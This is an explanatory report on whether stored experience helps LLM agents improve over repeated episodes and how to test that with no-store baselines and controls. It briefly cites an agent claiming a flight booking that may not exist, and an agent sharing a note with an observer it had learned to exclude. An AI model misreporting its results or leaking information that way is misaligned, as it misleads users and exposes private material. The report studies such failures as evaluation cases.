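# Do stored experiences make AI agents improve over repeated episodes, and how can the improvement be tested?

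## What an experience store is, and what counts as improvement

An experience store is a collection of records that an AI agent writes during some tasks and reads during later ones. The records may be full logs, short notes in plain language, written procedures or code. The agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Products already work this way. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) names Hermes and OpenClaw, two frameworks for personal assistants that carry files, memories and skills over from one session to the next.

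A store is useful because a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that shape its output, are usually frozen, or left unchanged, after release. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes the difficulties of changing them, including the training infrastructure required, the risk that new learning overwrites old abilities, and the need to repeat evaluation and safety checks for every update. Without a store, an agent that works out a difficult request today therefore starts from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow. A store lets the agent use what it learned earlier by changing the text that the model receives. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), a system that keeps a library of skills, the weights never change and all adaptation takes place in the external memory.

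### One agent, 200 requests

A hypothetical agent does the administrative work of an online shop. The owner gives it 200 requests, one after another, such as changing the price of a jacket, listing the five products that sold best in March, or cancelling an order. The agent works through the shop's admin website, clicking and typing as an employee would, and writes a note after each request. *WebArena* (2023), a widely used test environment for web agents, includes a store-management site like this one, with scripts that reset it to the same starting state.

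In this report, an *agent* is a model together with the software that lets it observe, act and use tools. The *harness* is everything in the agent except the model's weights: the prompts, tools, control code and memory. A score always measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains in its definitions. The experience store is part of the harness, so an agent with 150 stored notes is a different agent from one with none, even if their weights are identical.

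An *episode*, which Anthropic calls a trial, is one complete attempt at one task, from start to final score. The score should come from the state of the shop, not from the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A *run* is one pass through the sequence of episodes, here 200, starting from an empty store.

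The experience stored after an episode may be raw or condensed. *Raw experience* is the record of every page the agent saw and every click it made. *Condensed experience* is a lesson that a model has drawn from that record, such as "the sales report counts cancelled orders unless you set the status filter". Such a lesson is useful for requests other than the one that produced it, which is why *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) separates recalling a fact from reusing experience. In the paper's example, one agent solving a quadratic equation looks up the solutions it found last time, while another looks up the formula.

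### The loop in symbols

Wei and colleagues also give a notation that fits most designs. An agent consists of four parts: the model $F$, a retrieval procedure $R$, a prompt builder $C$ and an update procedure $U$. Tasks $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ arrive in order, with $T = 200$ in the shop. $M_t$ is the content of the store at the moment when task $x_t$ arrives, and $M_1$ is empty. Each episode then goes through the same steps:

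$$R_t = R(M_t, x_t), \qquad \tilde{C}_t = C(x_t, R_t), \qquad \hat{y}_t = F(\tilde{C}_t)$$

$$m_t = h(x_t, \hat{y}_t, f_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, m_t)$$

Suppose request 41 asks for the best-selling products in March. The retrieval procedure searches the 40 notes in $M_{41}$ and returns $R_{41}$, perhaps the note about cancelled orders from request 12. The prompt builder combines that note with the request into the prompt $\tilde{C}_{41}$. The model acts on the prompt and produces $\hat{y}_{41}$, which on a website is a series of clicks ending in an answer. A true checker, or another model acting as judge, then provides the *feedback* $f_{41}$, a signal about success. The function $h$ turns the task, output and feedback into a new entry $m_{41}$, and $U$ puts the entry into the store. $U$ may just append it, or it may summarise, merge or delete older entries.

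$F$ has no subscript $t$ because the model's weights are frozen, so the model is the same in episode 200 as in episode 1. In these equations, only $M$ connects one episode to the next.

In real tests, information can also carry over through files the agent left in a working folder or a conversation that nobody cleared. Xue and colleagues wipe the temporary context between episodes, so that any benefit must come through what the agent deliberately saved. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the working folder because its later tasks build on earlier ones. On its knowledge tasks, the agent OpenCode, running on the model GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 45.31 out of 100 when the testers reset everything before each task and 81.68 when they kept the earlier state. Learning updates were off in both conditions. Testers therefore need to know what else carried over between episodes before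 they credit an improvement to stored lessons.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The agent gets better with experience" can mean that it does better when it repeats a task, on later tasks that resemble earlier ones, or on tasks that weren't used to build the store. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Tablan and colleagues tested the same-task claim on 97 customer-service tasks from a banking benchmark. They ran each task four times, using their own product as the store, which started empty and stayed active throughout. The agent's average success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without the store when it learned only whether each episode had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the verified sequence of actions after a failure. An agent without a store cannot improve from one trial to the next, which suggests that the store caused the rise. But the agents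 attempted every task once before repeating any, and in that first pass those with and without a store performed at the same level, although the store could already have been accumulating notes from other tasks. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from repeating the same tasks. That is useful to a business whose customers keep asking the same things, but it is weak evidence of more general improvement, particularly when the store has already received the correct actions for the repeated task.

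An agent can improve at a repeated task without succeeding more often, for example by using fewer tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the token use of agents with similar success rates. Over repetitions of one task, GenericAgent's token use fell by about 68%, while OpenClaw's barely changed.

Retrying *within* an episode is different from improving over repeated episodes. Chen and colleagues allow an agent up to two more submissions after a failed one, with feedback in between. Of the attempts that went into a retry, 24.75% eventually passed with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 27.63% with GLM-5.3. No learning update ran between submissions, so an agent can recover this way without an experience store or any lesson for future tasks.

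The related-task claim is that experience from request 12 helps the agent with request 41. The less alike the tasks are, the harder this is. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) restricted what an agent could retrieve and found that records from the same type of task were more useful than records from other types, and that the unrestricted store was better than either. As an upper bound, the study also let agents retrieve records of the test tasks themselves, and success rose far above the level reached with the ordinary store. A few exact repeats in a sequence of supposedly new tasks can account for much of the apparent gain.

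The held-out claim is the hardest to support. A *held-out task* is one that played no part in building or selecting the store or the agent. In *EvoAgentBench* (2026), a method may learn only from training tasks, and its result is the average of $r_m(x) - r_0(x)$ over the test tasks, where $r_m(x)$ is the score on task $x$ with the method's accumulated experience and $r_0(x)$ is the score without it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of held-out episode in a simulated trading market. Similar episodes differ from the training episodes in how the market unfolds and in its parameters, while shifted episodes also change how the agent sees the market or whom it trades against. The best method, SkillBoost, beat the baseline by 1.597 points on similar episodes and by 0.537 on shifted ones. Another method, SkillOpt, beat the baseline by 0.763 on similar episodes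 but scored 0.273 below it on shifted ones.

A single experiment can support one of these claims without supporting another. Chen and colleagues compared scores with learning updates on and off, first over all 144 tasks of their capability test and then over the 30 unseen tasks at the end of each line of practice. For the agent Adaptive Auto-Harness on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the difference was +1.23 points overall and +13.27 on the unseen tasks. For ZCode on GLM-5.3, it was +5.95 overall and −0.18 on the unseen tasks. However, ZCode had no learning procedure enabled in either condition, so updates cannot have caused its 5.95-point difference. Since a difference of that size can occur without learning, the 13.27-point difference needs to be confirmed in repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

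### Improvement as a difference

All three claims need a standard of comparison. Comparing the agent with its own past is natural but unsound, because the requests change. If it solved half of the requests in January and three quarters in April, the difference in requests could explain the increase.

The standard that works is counterfactual. Let $s(x, M)$ be the score that an agent can expect on task $x$ with store $M$. It is an expected score because the same agent on the same task does not always get the same result. The improvement due to the store at episode $t$ is then

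$$G_t = s(x_t, M_t) - s(x_t, \varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty store. In words: the score with the store, minus the score that the same agent would have had at that point without it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, use the same quantity under the name of gain. Whatever makes task $x_t$ easy or hard for this particular agent enters both terms and drops out.

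A tester has to run the task twice, because a single episode can't give both terms. One run uses the store, and the other is a *no-store baseline*, in which the same agent does the same tasks without access to anything from earlier episodes. This is impossible with a human employee, but it can be done with a software agent for the cost of the extra run if the shop resets to its starting state.

An invented example shows what goes wrong without the baseline. Two shops each send their own agent 200 requests, and the table gives the share each agent solves in each block of 50.

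| | Requests 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A, with store | 52% | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Shop A, no store | 52% | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Shop B, with store | 70% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Shop B, no store | 70% | 58% | 46% | 34% |

In Shop A the success rate rises by 26 points, but none of the gain comes from the store. The later requests were easier, mostly price changes instead of sales reports. In Shop B the owner assigns harder work over the weeks, and the success rate falls by 18 points. Without the store it would have fallen by 36, so $G$ is 18 points in the last block. A reader who saw only the two "with store" lines would wrongly conclude that the agent in Shop A had learned and the agent in Shop B had not.

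A test by Asawa and colleagues gives a real example close to Shop B. An agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database. Its score frequently drops to zero without experience, but stays above a minimum level with it. The gain comes from the baseline's failures rather than from a rise in the score with experience.

A high score is no better evidence of learning than a rising one. Asawa and colleagues gave two models the same kind of notepad to keep from task to task. On their normalised scales, GPT-5.4 had a reward of 8.0% and a gain of 7.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a reward of 3.5% and a gain of 18.2%. The rewards are too uncertain to rank the models, but the difference in gains is well outside the error ranges, so Claude got far more out of its experience despite its lower reward.

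$G$ can also be negative. Xue and colleagues compared otherwise matched runs with persistence switched on and off. Hermes on GPT-5.4 scored 0.75 with its saved experience and 0.51 without it, but Agent-Zero, another agent framework, running on the model MiniMax-M2.7, scored 0.08 lower with saved experience than without it.

An agent "without the store" can be one that never kept anything during the run, or one that kept a store but has no access to it during the test. Lin and colleagues measure both. If the store is the only thing that differs, the two should score the same apart from chance. They did not for a method called Reflection. It beat the agent that never kept anything by about 0.17 points on both kinds of held-out episode, but switching off its store lowered its score by only 0.015 points. Most of that small advantage therefore came either from chance or from something other than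 the stored text.

A no-store baseline on the same tasks thus deals with differences in difficulty and leaves other explanations open. Seven of them can create or inflate a gain:

- extra attempts at the task
- extra computation, spent on writing, searching and reading the store
- chance
- a favourable order of tasks
- *leakage*, meaning information about the test's answers that reaches the agent by a route that would not exist in real use
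- prior knowledge, which the model had all along and a note merely prompts it to use
- the mere presence of added text in the prompt, whatever its content

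## How stores write, retrieve and reuse experience, and the gains first reported

The designer of a store has to decide what the agent writes down, when it writes, and which entries are added to its prompt later. The main designs date from 2023 and 2024, and newer systems mostly refine them.

### Early designs: reflections, insights and programs

Shinn, Berman and colleagues built one of the first stores of lessons in *Reflexion* (2023). An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator marks the attempt a success or a failure. After a failure, a language model reads the log and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead. The harness then resets the task and adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. The store usually holds one to three notes, all about the current task, so no search is needed.

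The test with the most attempts used GPT-3 on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent might have to chill a tomato in the fridge. Over 12 trials, the agent with reflections solved 130 of the tasks. The baseline agent also got new attempts, but without reflections, and it stopped improving after six or seven trials, so extra attempts alone don't explain the difference. The result is an *any-of-k success*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and it supports only the claim about repeating the same task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one before allowing another try, a check that few users could provide.

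*ExpeL* (2024) carried lessons over to new tasks. Its agent first practises on training tasks, with retries. A model compares the failed and successful attempts and maintains a list of general insights. It can add insights, reword them, or vote them up or down. For a new task, the prompt contains the whole list and the logs of the most similar tasks the agent has solved, so ExpeL combines condensed and raw experience.

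*Voyager* (2023), an agent for the game Minecraft, stored programs instead of advice. After a program passed a check, the harness filed it under a description of what it did. For each new task, the harness retrieved the programs whose descriptions matched best, and new programs could call old ones.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, applied executable skills to websites and measured the benefit of checking them before storage. After an episode that a model judges successful, their system writes Python functions such as `search_product`, which fills in the search box and presses Enter. It then rewrites the original log to call the new functions, deletes everything after the last of those calls, and has the agent finish the task from there. Without the deletion, the log would end with the right answer, and replaying it would make any function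 look useful. A function enters the store only if the agent solves the task again, the replay uses the function, and every call to it changes something in the environment.

On WebArena's shopping site, the success rate was 32.6% with unchecked skills in plain text, 39.0% with checked skills turned into text and placed in the prompt, and 40.1% with checked skills that the agent could call as functions. Most of the gain thus seems to come from checking the skills rather than from providing them as code. The check requires a second, partial attempt at the task.

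### One request through two stores

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares two agents helping a customer of WebArena's shop who asks for the date of their first purchase. The agent without an experience store looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the latest purchase. The agent with a store retrieved a hint from an earlier task, went through the full order history and found the right date.

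Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, introduced a store, AWM for short, that keeps workflows from successful episodes only. A workflow is a short routine that several tasks might share. When the episode ends, a model acting as judge reads the request and the log. If the judge sees a failure, AWM stores nothing. If it sees a success, a model extracts routines of at least two steps and replaces specific values, such as a product name, with variables. Suppose the agent did find the full history. An invented entry in AWM's format would look like this:

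```
shopping: Find the date of the oldest order
To find the oldest order, I need the full order history.
click('my_account_id')
click('view_all_orders_id')
The newest orders come first, so I will open the last page.
click('last_page_id')
send_msg_to_user('{date_of_oldest_order}')
```

AWM keeps a separate collection of workflows for each website and puts the whole collection into the prompt for the next task on that site. This is practical because the collections are small, with about seven workflows each on WebArena.

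ReasoningBank learns from failures too. Its judge also sorts episodes into successes and failures, but then a model writes up to three entries in either case, explaining why the attempt worked or how to avoid the mistake. After the wrong answer about the first purchase, an invented entry in its format might be:

```
Title: Check the complete record before answering
Description: A summary table may omit the item in question.
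Content: When a question asks for the first, last or total of
something, do not rely on a list of recent items. Open the full
list, check how it is sorted, and go through all its pages.
```

To retrieve entries, the harness turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It finds the past request whose embedding is closest to the new one's and puts the titles and contents of that request's entries into the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. It also instructs the agent to discuss at each step whether to use each entry. The agent without a store does not get that instruction, so part of any gain could come from the extra deliberation rather than from the entries.

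Ouyang and colleagues tested several of these choices on the shopping site with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent solved 39.0% of tasks without a store, 46.5% with entries from successes only, and 49.7% with entries from failures as well. Retrieving more past episodes lowered the rate, to 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. The judge agreed with the true result in only 72.7% of cases, but success rates were similar with simulated judges whose accuracy ranged from 70% to 90%. This may be because a lesson can be sound even when the judge is wrong about the episode. The advice to open the full list, for example, is good whether or not the agent got the date right. Judging errors probably harm AWM more, because a failed episode judged successful puts a wrong procedure into the store.

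### A playbook that grows by small edits

Some stores are a single text that a model rewrites after every task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found that a rewrite can delete most of the text. In their test of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a store of this kind, the text was 18,282 tokens long at step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without a store.

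ACE is a playbook of separate bullet points, each with an identifier and counters for how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. The same model plays three roles. As Generator, it attempts the task and marks which bullets were helpful or harmful. As Reflector, it draws lessons from the log in up to five rounds. As Curator, it turns the lessons into a few new or changed bullets. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, and a further step removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. Because no model rewrites the whole playbook, one bad update can't erase everything else.

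Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. They report an average gain of 10.6% over strong baselines on agent tasks. The playbook could improve without correct answers, using only the results of running the agent's code. In the test that updated the playbook during the run, every method received the same shuffled sequence of tasks. The agent attempted each task before lessons from it entered the playbook. Gains in this test therefore can't be explained by an easy-to-hard order or direct copying from the current task, but ACE still uses extra computation for reflection that a plain agent doesn't.

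### The gains on WebArena

The table gives developer-reported success rates for three stores. For each, a model judge helped decide what entered the store, but WebArena's own checking programs produced the scores.

| Store | Model | Tasks | Without store | With store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM, 2024 | GPT-4 | 812 | 23.5% or 15.0% | 35.5% |
| AWM, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 812 | 32.7% | 36.3% |
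| Python skills | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 812 | 32.7% | 40.4% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 684 | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 684 | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 684 | 41.7% | 46.3% |

AWM's original gain depends heavily on the baseline. BrowserGym, an agent that received each web page in two formats, had a published score of 23.5%. When Wang, Mao and colleagues restricted it to the one format that AWM used, it scored 15.0%. AWM's gain is therefore 12.0 percentage points over the original BrowserGym agent and 20.5 over the restricted version, which is more similar to AWM.

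Wang, Gandhi and colleagues ran AWM on a newer model to compare it with their own method, which writes skills in Python. AWM raised the success rate from 32.7% to 36.3%, or about 29 more tasks out of 812. This increase is now often cited for AWM, but it isn't in the original paper. The gain was smaller than with GPT-4, perhaps because the newer model could already do much of what the workflows had taught GPT-4, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

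WebArena generates many of its tasks from templates, so a workflow might help only with near copies of the task that produced it. Wang, Mao and colleagues tested this on a subset with one task per template. AWM solved 33.2% of these tasks and the single-format baseline 20.5%, which is good evidence that workflows also help with related tasks. The gain of 12.7 points is smaller than on the full set, which could be because the subset had no near copies, because the agent had fewer episodes to learn from, or both.

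ReasoningBank's gain of 7.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro corresponds to about 49 of 684 tasks. Ouyang and colleagues left out the map site because of technical problems. Extra computation is unlikely to explain much of the gain, since they report that the agent with the store used only about 4% more tokens per task, including those for judging and writing entries. Their evidence for transfer between websites is weaker. Only 29 tasks span several sites, and on these the agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro went from two successes (6.9%) to four (13.8%).

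The same study also tested AWM for comparison. AWM gained 3.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lost 0.9 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results may understate what AWM can do, because the study used ReasoningBank's retrieval, which selects the closest past episode, while the original AWM puts every workflow for the site into the prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues do not state how many runs they made or what order the tasks came in. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* that studies of web agents usually report a single run, and that tests of stores typically follow the benchmark's default order, which goes roughly from easy to hard. When they re-tested with a stronger baseline, AWM scored slightly below the agent without a store, and ReasoningBank's small gain became a loss once they shuffled the tasks.

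### More than ten methods on the same tasks

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers differ in their models, tasks and baselines as well as their stores. Wei and colleagues reduced this problem by testing more than ten methods with the same procedure. Their benchmark, Evo-Memory, turns existing test sets into streams of tasks, with one fixed order per set. The single-turn tasks, which need only one answer, are exam questions, competition mathematics and choosing software tools. The multi-turn tasks are household chores, navigation, science experiments and planning, all in simulated environments. The feedback is whether the agent succeeded, which is more reliable than the model judges' verdicts on WebArena.

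Wei and colleagues added three methods of their own. ExpRAG is a very simple store that saves each task with the agent's output and the feedback, then adds the four past cases most similar to the new task to the prompt. ExpRecent uses recent cases instead of similar ones. ReMem lets the agent reason about the retrieved entries and discard unhelpful ones while it works.

The table shows average scores with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For multi-turn tasks, the score is the share of tasks solved.

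| Method | Single-turn, Claude | Single-turn, Gemini | Multi-turn, Claude | Multi-turn, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| History | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| ReAct | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| A-Mem | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| SelfRAG | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| MemOS | 0.55 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Mem0 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| LangMem | 0.49 | 0.57 | – | – |
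| Dynamic Cheatsheet, cumulative | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, with retrieval | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| AWM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| ExpRecent | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| ExpRAG | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| ReMem | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

On single-turn tasks, most stores made little difference, and several lowered scores. LangMem, AWM and both versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet scored below the baseline with both models. On two sets of 30 mathematics problems, Claude solved five and four without a store, but only one in each set with AWM. A workflow for one competition problem apparently helps little with the next. ExpRAG's clearest single-turn gain was in choosing tools, where an earlier case may directly show which tool to call. With Claude, one measure of accuracy on that task rose from 0.76 to 0.88.

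The multi-turn gains are much larger, but their size again depends on the baseline. ExpRAG raised Claude's success rate from 0.24 to 0.63. ReAct, a standard method that alternates between reasoning and acting, reached 0.57 without storing anything from earlier tasks. ExpRAG therefore beat ReAct by only 0.06, and AWM, Mem0 and most of the other stores did worse than ReAct. ReMem's lead of 0.21 over ReAct is stronger evidence that stored experience helps. With Gemini, ExpRAG beat ReAct by 0.14, so plain retrieval of past cases does seem to add something.

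Stores helped most when tasks were similar. Across the test sets, ReMem's gain correlated with task similarity at 0.72 with Gemini and 0.56 with Claude. Good feedback also mattered. When Wei and colleagues stored failed episodes alongside successful ones, ExpRAG's success rate on household tasks with Gemini fell from 0.59 to 0.25, slightly below the History baseline of 0.28. Task order also affected results. With Claude, ExpRAG averaged 0.69 on two environments when the hard tasks came first and 0.57 when the easy tasks came first.

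Wei and colleagues don't say how many runs they did, and each simulated environment has only 60 to 134 tasks, so differences of a few hundredths in the table mean little. The more robust finding is that a simple store of past cases did better on multi-turn tasks than most of the elaborate designs.

### What no model could know beforehand

The best argument for storing experience is that some useful facts aren't in any model's training data. Examples include where a particular shop keeps its customer reviews, which of its reports count cancelled orders, and what an internal tool does with an empty field. Such facts may be private, newer than the model, or arbitrary. This argument doesn't depend on the model being weak, so it should still hold as models improve.

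The Python skills contain facts of this kind. One function, `open_marketing_reviews`, records that the shop's admin site lists reviews under "Marketing" and then "All Reviews". Another depended on the layout of WebArena's shop, where it sorted products through a drop-down menu, and was useless on the retailer Target's website, where sorting opens a sidebar. AWM's learning curve on the map site also fits the argument. The success rate rose quickly over the first 40 or so tasks and then levelled off, as it would if the site had a limited number of routines to learn, though ordering the tasks from easy to hard could produce a similar curve.

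An agent that can explore will often discover such facts during the episode. When it does, a store saves effort more than it adds successes. With ReasoningBank, the average successful episode on the shopping site took 4.7 steps instead of 6.8. One task, buying the cheapest of the best-rated men's shoes, took 10 steps instead of 29 because the agent had a stored entry on how to filter by category.

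ReasoningBank, however, prompts its model for lessons that aren't tied to specific websites or requests. Such lessons apply in more places, but they leave out the details that no model could know. A stronger model may "check the complete record before answering" without being told to, but it still has to look up where a particular site keeps that record. If the argument is right, stores that keep such local details should remain more useful as models improve, and the fairest test for them is an environment that the model has never seen.

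## How to arrange episodes and measure change across them

Testing an experience store requires deciding which tasks the agent gets, in what order, and when it may read from or write to the store. These decisions determine whether the result can support the same-task, related-task or held-out claim. Most studies use one of four layouts or combine several.

### Four layouts

The simplest layout repeats the same task and compares the attempts, but it can show only that the agent improves at that task. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such improvement carries over to new tasks, using three systems, including ReasoningBank. For each model, the researchers chose tasks that it had failed three times without a store. The agent learned only from failed episodes and never saw a score. After each update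 to the store, the agent retried the failed task once. At intervals, the researchers froze the store and tested the agent on a fixed set of unseen tasks. Some of the retries succeeded, but scores on the unseen tasks rose little and sometimes fell, even over 800 episodes of household tasks.

Wrong lessons explain only part of this. When the researchers kept only the entries they had checked by hand, retries succeeded somewhat more often in all five configurations, but in four of them the final score on unseen tasks was no higher than with no experience. The correct entries were too closely tied to the steps of the original task. Agents that learned from successful episodes gained more on unseen tasks, so the finding applies mainly to learning from failure alone.

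The second layout is a stream of different tasks. In *StreamBench*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) turned existing test sets into shuffled sequences, told the agent only whether each answer was right, and averaged its score over the whole sequence. One of their methods stores only correct answers and shows similar ones to the agent later. On medical diagnosis, it raised average accuracy across three models from 52.9% to 70.6%. However, a prompt with a few fixed, correct examples reached 61.0%, so almost half of the gain might come from having worked examples rather than from learning during the sequence.

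*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also ran tasks in a strict order and varied how many recent successful records the agent received. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, success on database tasks rose from 19% with no records to 73% with four and 78% with 64. On operating-system tasks, it rose from 43% with no records to 50% with four but dropped to 42% with 32. A stream like this can support the related-task claim if an agent without a store does the same tasks, but not the held-out claim, because the store keeps changing in response to the scored tasks.

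In the third layout, the agent explores first and then takes a held-out test with the store frozen. In *EvoDisco* (2026), the agent can retrieve entries during this test but cannot write or reorganise them. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) alternates practice and testing. At each level of a programming course with hidden rules, the agent makes up to three practice attempts and then writes one test program that is scored. The baseline is an agent with an empty store. Another agent receives all the earlier practice programs and feedback in its prompt, to test whether condensing the experience works better than supplying it in full.

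A single test at the end can miss losses along the way. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that transferred well to new tasks did not necessarily retain what they had gained, and that later experience could alter earlier gains. Measuring both transfer and retention therefore requires testing at several points and returning to some early tasks.

The fourth layout runs matched sequences, some with the store on and others with it off. It can be combined with any of the other three, and it is the only one that can show on its own that the store caused a difference.

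| Layout | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same task repeated | Improvement at that task | Whether other tasks benefit |
| Stream of different tasks | Improvement at related tasks, given a no-store baseline | Whether the store helps outside the stream |
| Exploration, then held-out tests | Improvement at new tasks, given a no-store baseline | Whether the store stays useful as it keeps growing |
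| Matched sequences, store on and off | Access to the store made the difference | Which property of the store was responsible |

### Five measures and a ceiling

Let $s_t$ be the agent's score in episode $t$ with the store, and $b_t$ the score of the same agent on the same task without it. There are $T$ episodes. The average score is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

The *learning gain* is the mean of the last $k$ episodes minus the mean of the first $k$:

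$$L_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} s_t - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} s_t$$

The *learning slope* is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode. With $\bar{t}$ as the mean of the episode numbers, it is

$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar{t})(s_t-\bar{s})}{\sum_t (t-\bar{t})^2}$$

The *on-off gap* compares the two averages, and the *difference in differences* compares the two learning gains:

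$$\Delta = \bar{s} - \bar{b}, \qquad D = L_s - L_b$$

The on-off gap estimates the average of the improvement $G_t$ defined earlier. $D$ also equals the gap over the last $k$ episodes minus the gap over the first $k$, so it measures whether the gap widens.

In an invented example, an agent does six tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. It then does a second set of easier tasks, which raises each score by 40 points, up to the maximum of 100.

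| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, with store | 40 | 50 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 80 |
| First set, no store | 40 | 44 | 48 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Easier set, with store | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Easier set, no store | 80 | 84 | 88 | 88 | 92 | 96 |

With $k = 2$, the five measures come out as follows.

| Measure | First set | Easier set |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with store | 60.0 | 94.2 |
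| Learning gain with store | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Learning slope with store | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| On-off gap | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| Difference in differences | 18.0 | 3.0 |

On the first set, the agent with a store gained 30 points, but the agent without one also gained 12, because the later tasks were easier. The difference in differences is 18 points, because the gap between the two agents grew from 3 points in the first two episodes to 21 in the last two.

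The store helps just as much on the easier set, but the scores are too close to the maximum to reflect it. The learning gain, slope and gap all fall by about half, and the difference in differences falls by five sixths. Only the average improves, mostly because the tasks are easier. If the later tasks were so easy that both agents scored 100, the gap would be zero and $D$ would be −3, which would wrongly suggest that the store had become less useful.

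Even without a ceiling, the measures can disagree for good reasons. A store that provides its full benefit after one episode has a large on-off gap that hardly widens. A shop owner might be very happy with that result, but it would not show that an agent keeps improving with experience. The slope also describes learning poorly when the improvement isn't steady. If an agent learns quickly and then levels off, its slope gets smaller the longer the test goes on.

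*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) has a recent example of scores near a ceiling. GPT-6 Astra worked through eight sequences of 20 episodes, with tasks such as tightening a nut or putting a peg in a hole. Over the last five episodes of each sequence, the mean score was 71.2 with only the task memory that every condition shared. It was 90.0 when the agent also kept notes, and 98.0 when it learned each episode's official result before writing its notes. The late on-off gap is large, at 18.8 points without the official results and 26.8 with them. But with only two points left to gain, the test could hardly register any further learning, and the 8-point benefit of knowing the results may be an underestimate.

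One remedy is to choose tasks that the agent often fails without a store, but choosing them by their scores can create a false gain. In *EvoMemBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 kinds of memory and sorted one set of tasks into easy, medium and hard by DeepSeek-V3.2's scores without a store. On the easy tasks, the model scored 52.1% without a store and 50.0% with the best one. On the hard tasks, the scores were 0.0% and 13.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that memory helps more on difficult tasks. They may be right, but the score of exactly zero suggests that they used the same results both to sort the tasks and as the baseline. Tasks on which the model had been unlucky would then count as hard, and a second attempt would improve on them even without a store. Running a new baseline after the sorting would remove this problem.

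### PAST-Bench: matched sessions with the store on and off

PAST-Bench, by Xue and colleagues, is designed to measure the on-off gap. It has 26 scenarios with 204 episodes in total, and each scenario is a short sequence of tasks for a personal assistant. In one scenario, the agent learns that outside observers may appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the notes themselves. In a later session, the user asks it to share a planning note with "the people who should receive it". In one failed episode, Hermes sent the note to all four participants, including an observer.

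The episodes have four roles. *Cold* episodes measure the agent's performance before it has any stored experiences. *Learning* episodes provide a fact, a procedure or a correction. *Evaluation* episodes test whether the agent uses that information later without a reminder. *Control* episodes test other explanations for a change in performance, for example by removing the earlier information, adding irrelevant or outdated information, or offering the agent the wrong skill.

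The harness clears the conversation between episodes and runs each evaluation episode twice, once with access to what the agent saved and once without, keeping the model, prompt, tools and grader the same. The gap for a scenario is

$$\Delta_f = S_f^{\text{on}} - S_f^{\text{off}}$$

where $S_f$ is the average score over the evaluation episodes of scenario $f$. The baseline is this matched run, not the cold episodes, which contain different tasks. Xue and colleagues count a gap as evidence of improvement only if it is larger than the control episodes can explain. The overall gap gives equal weight to four capabilities: remembering facts, reusing procedures, looking up information at the right moment, and replacing outdated information.

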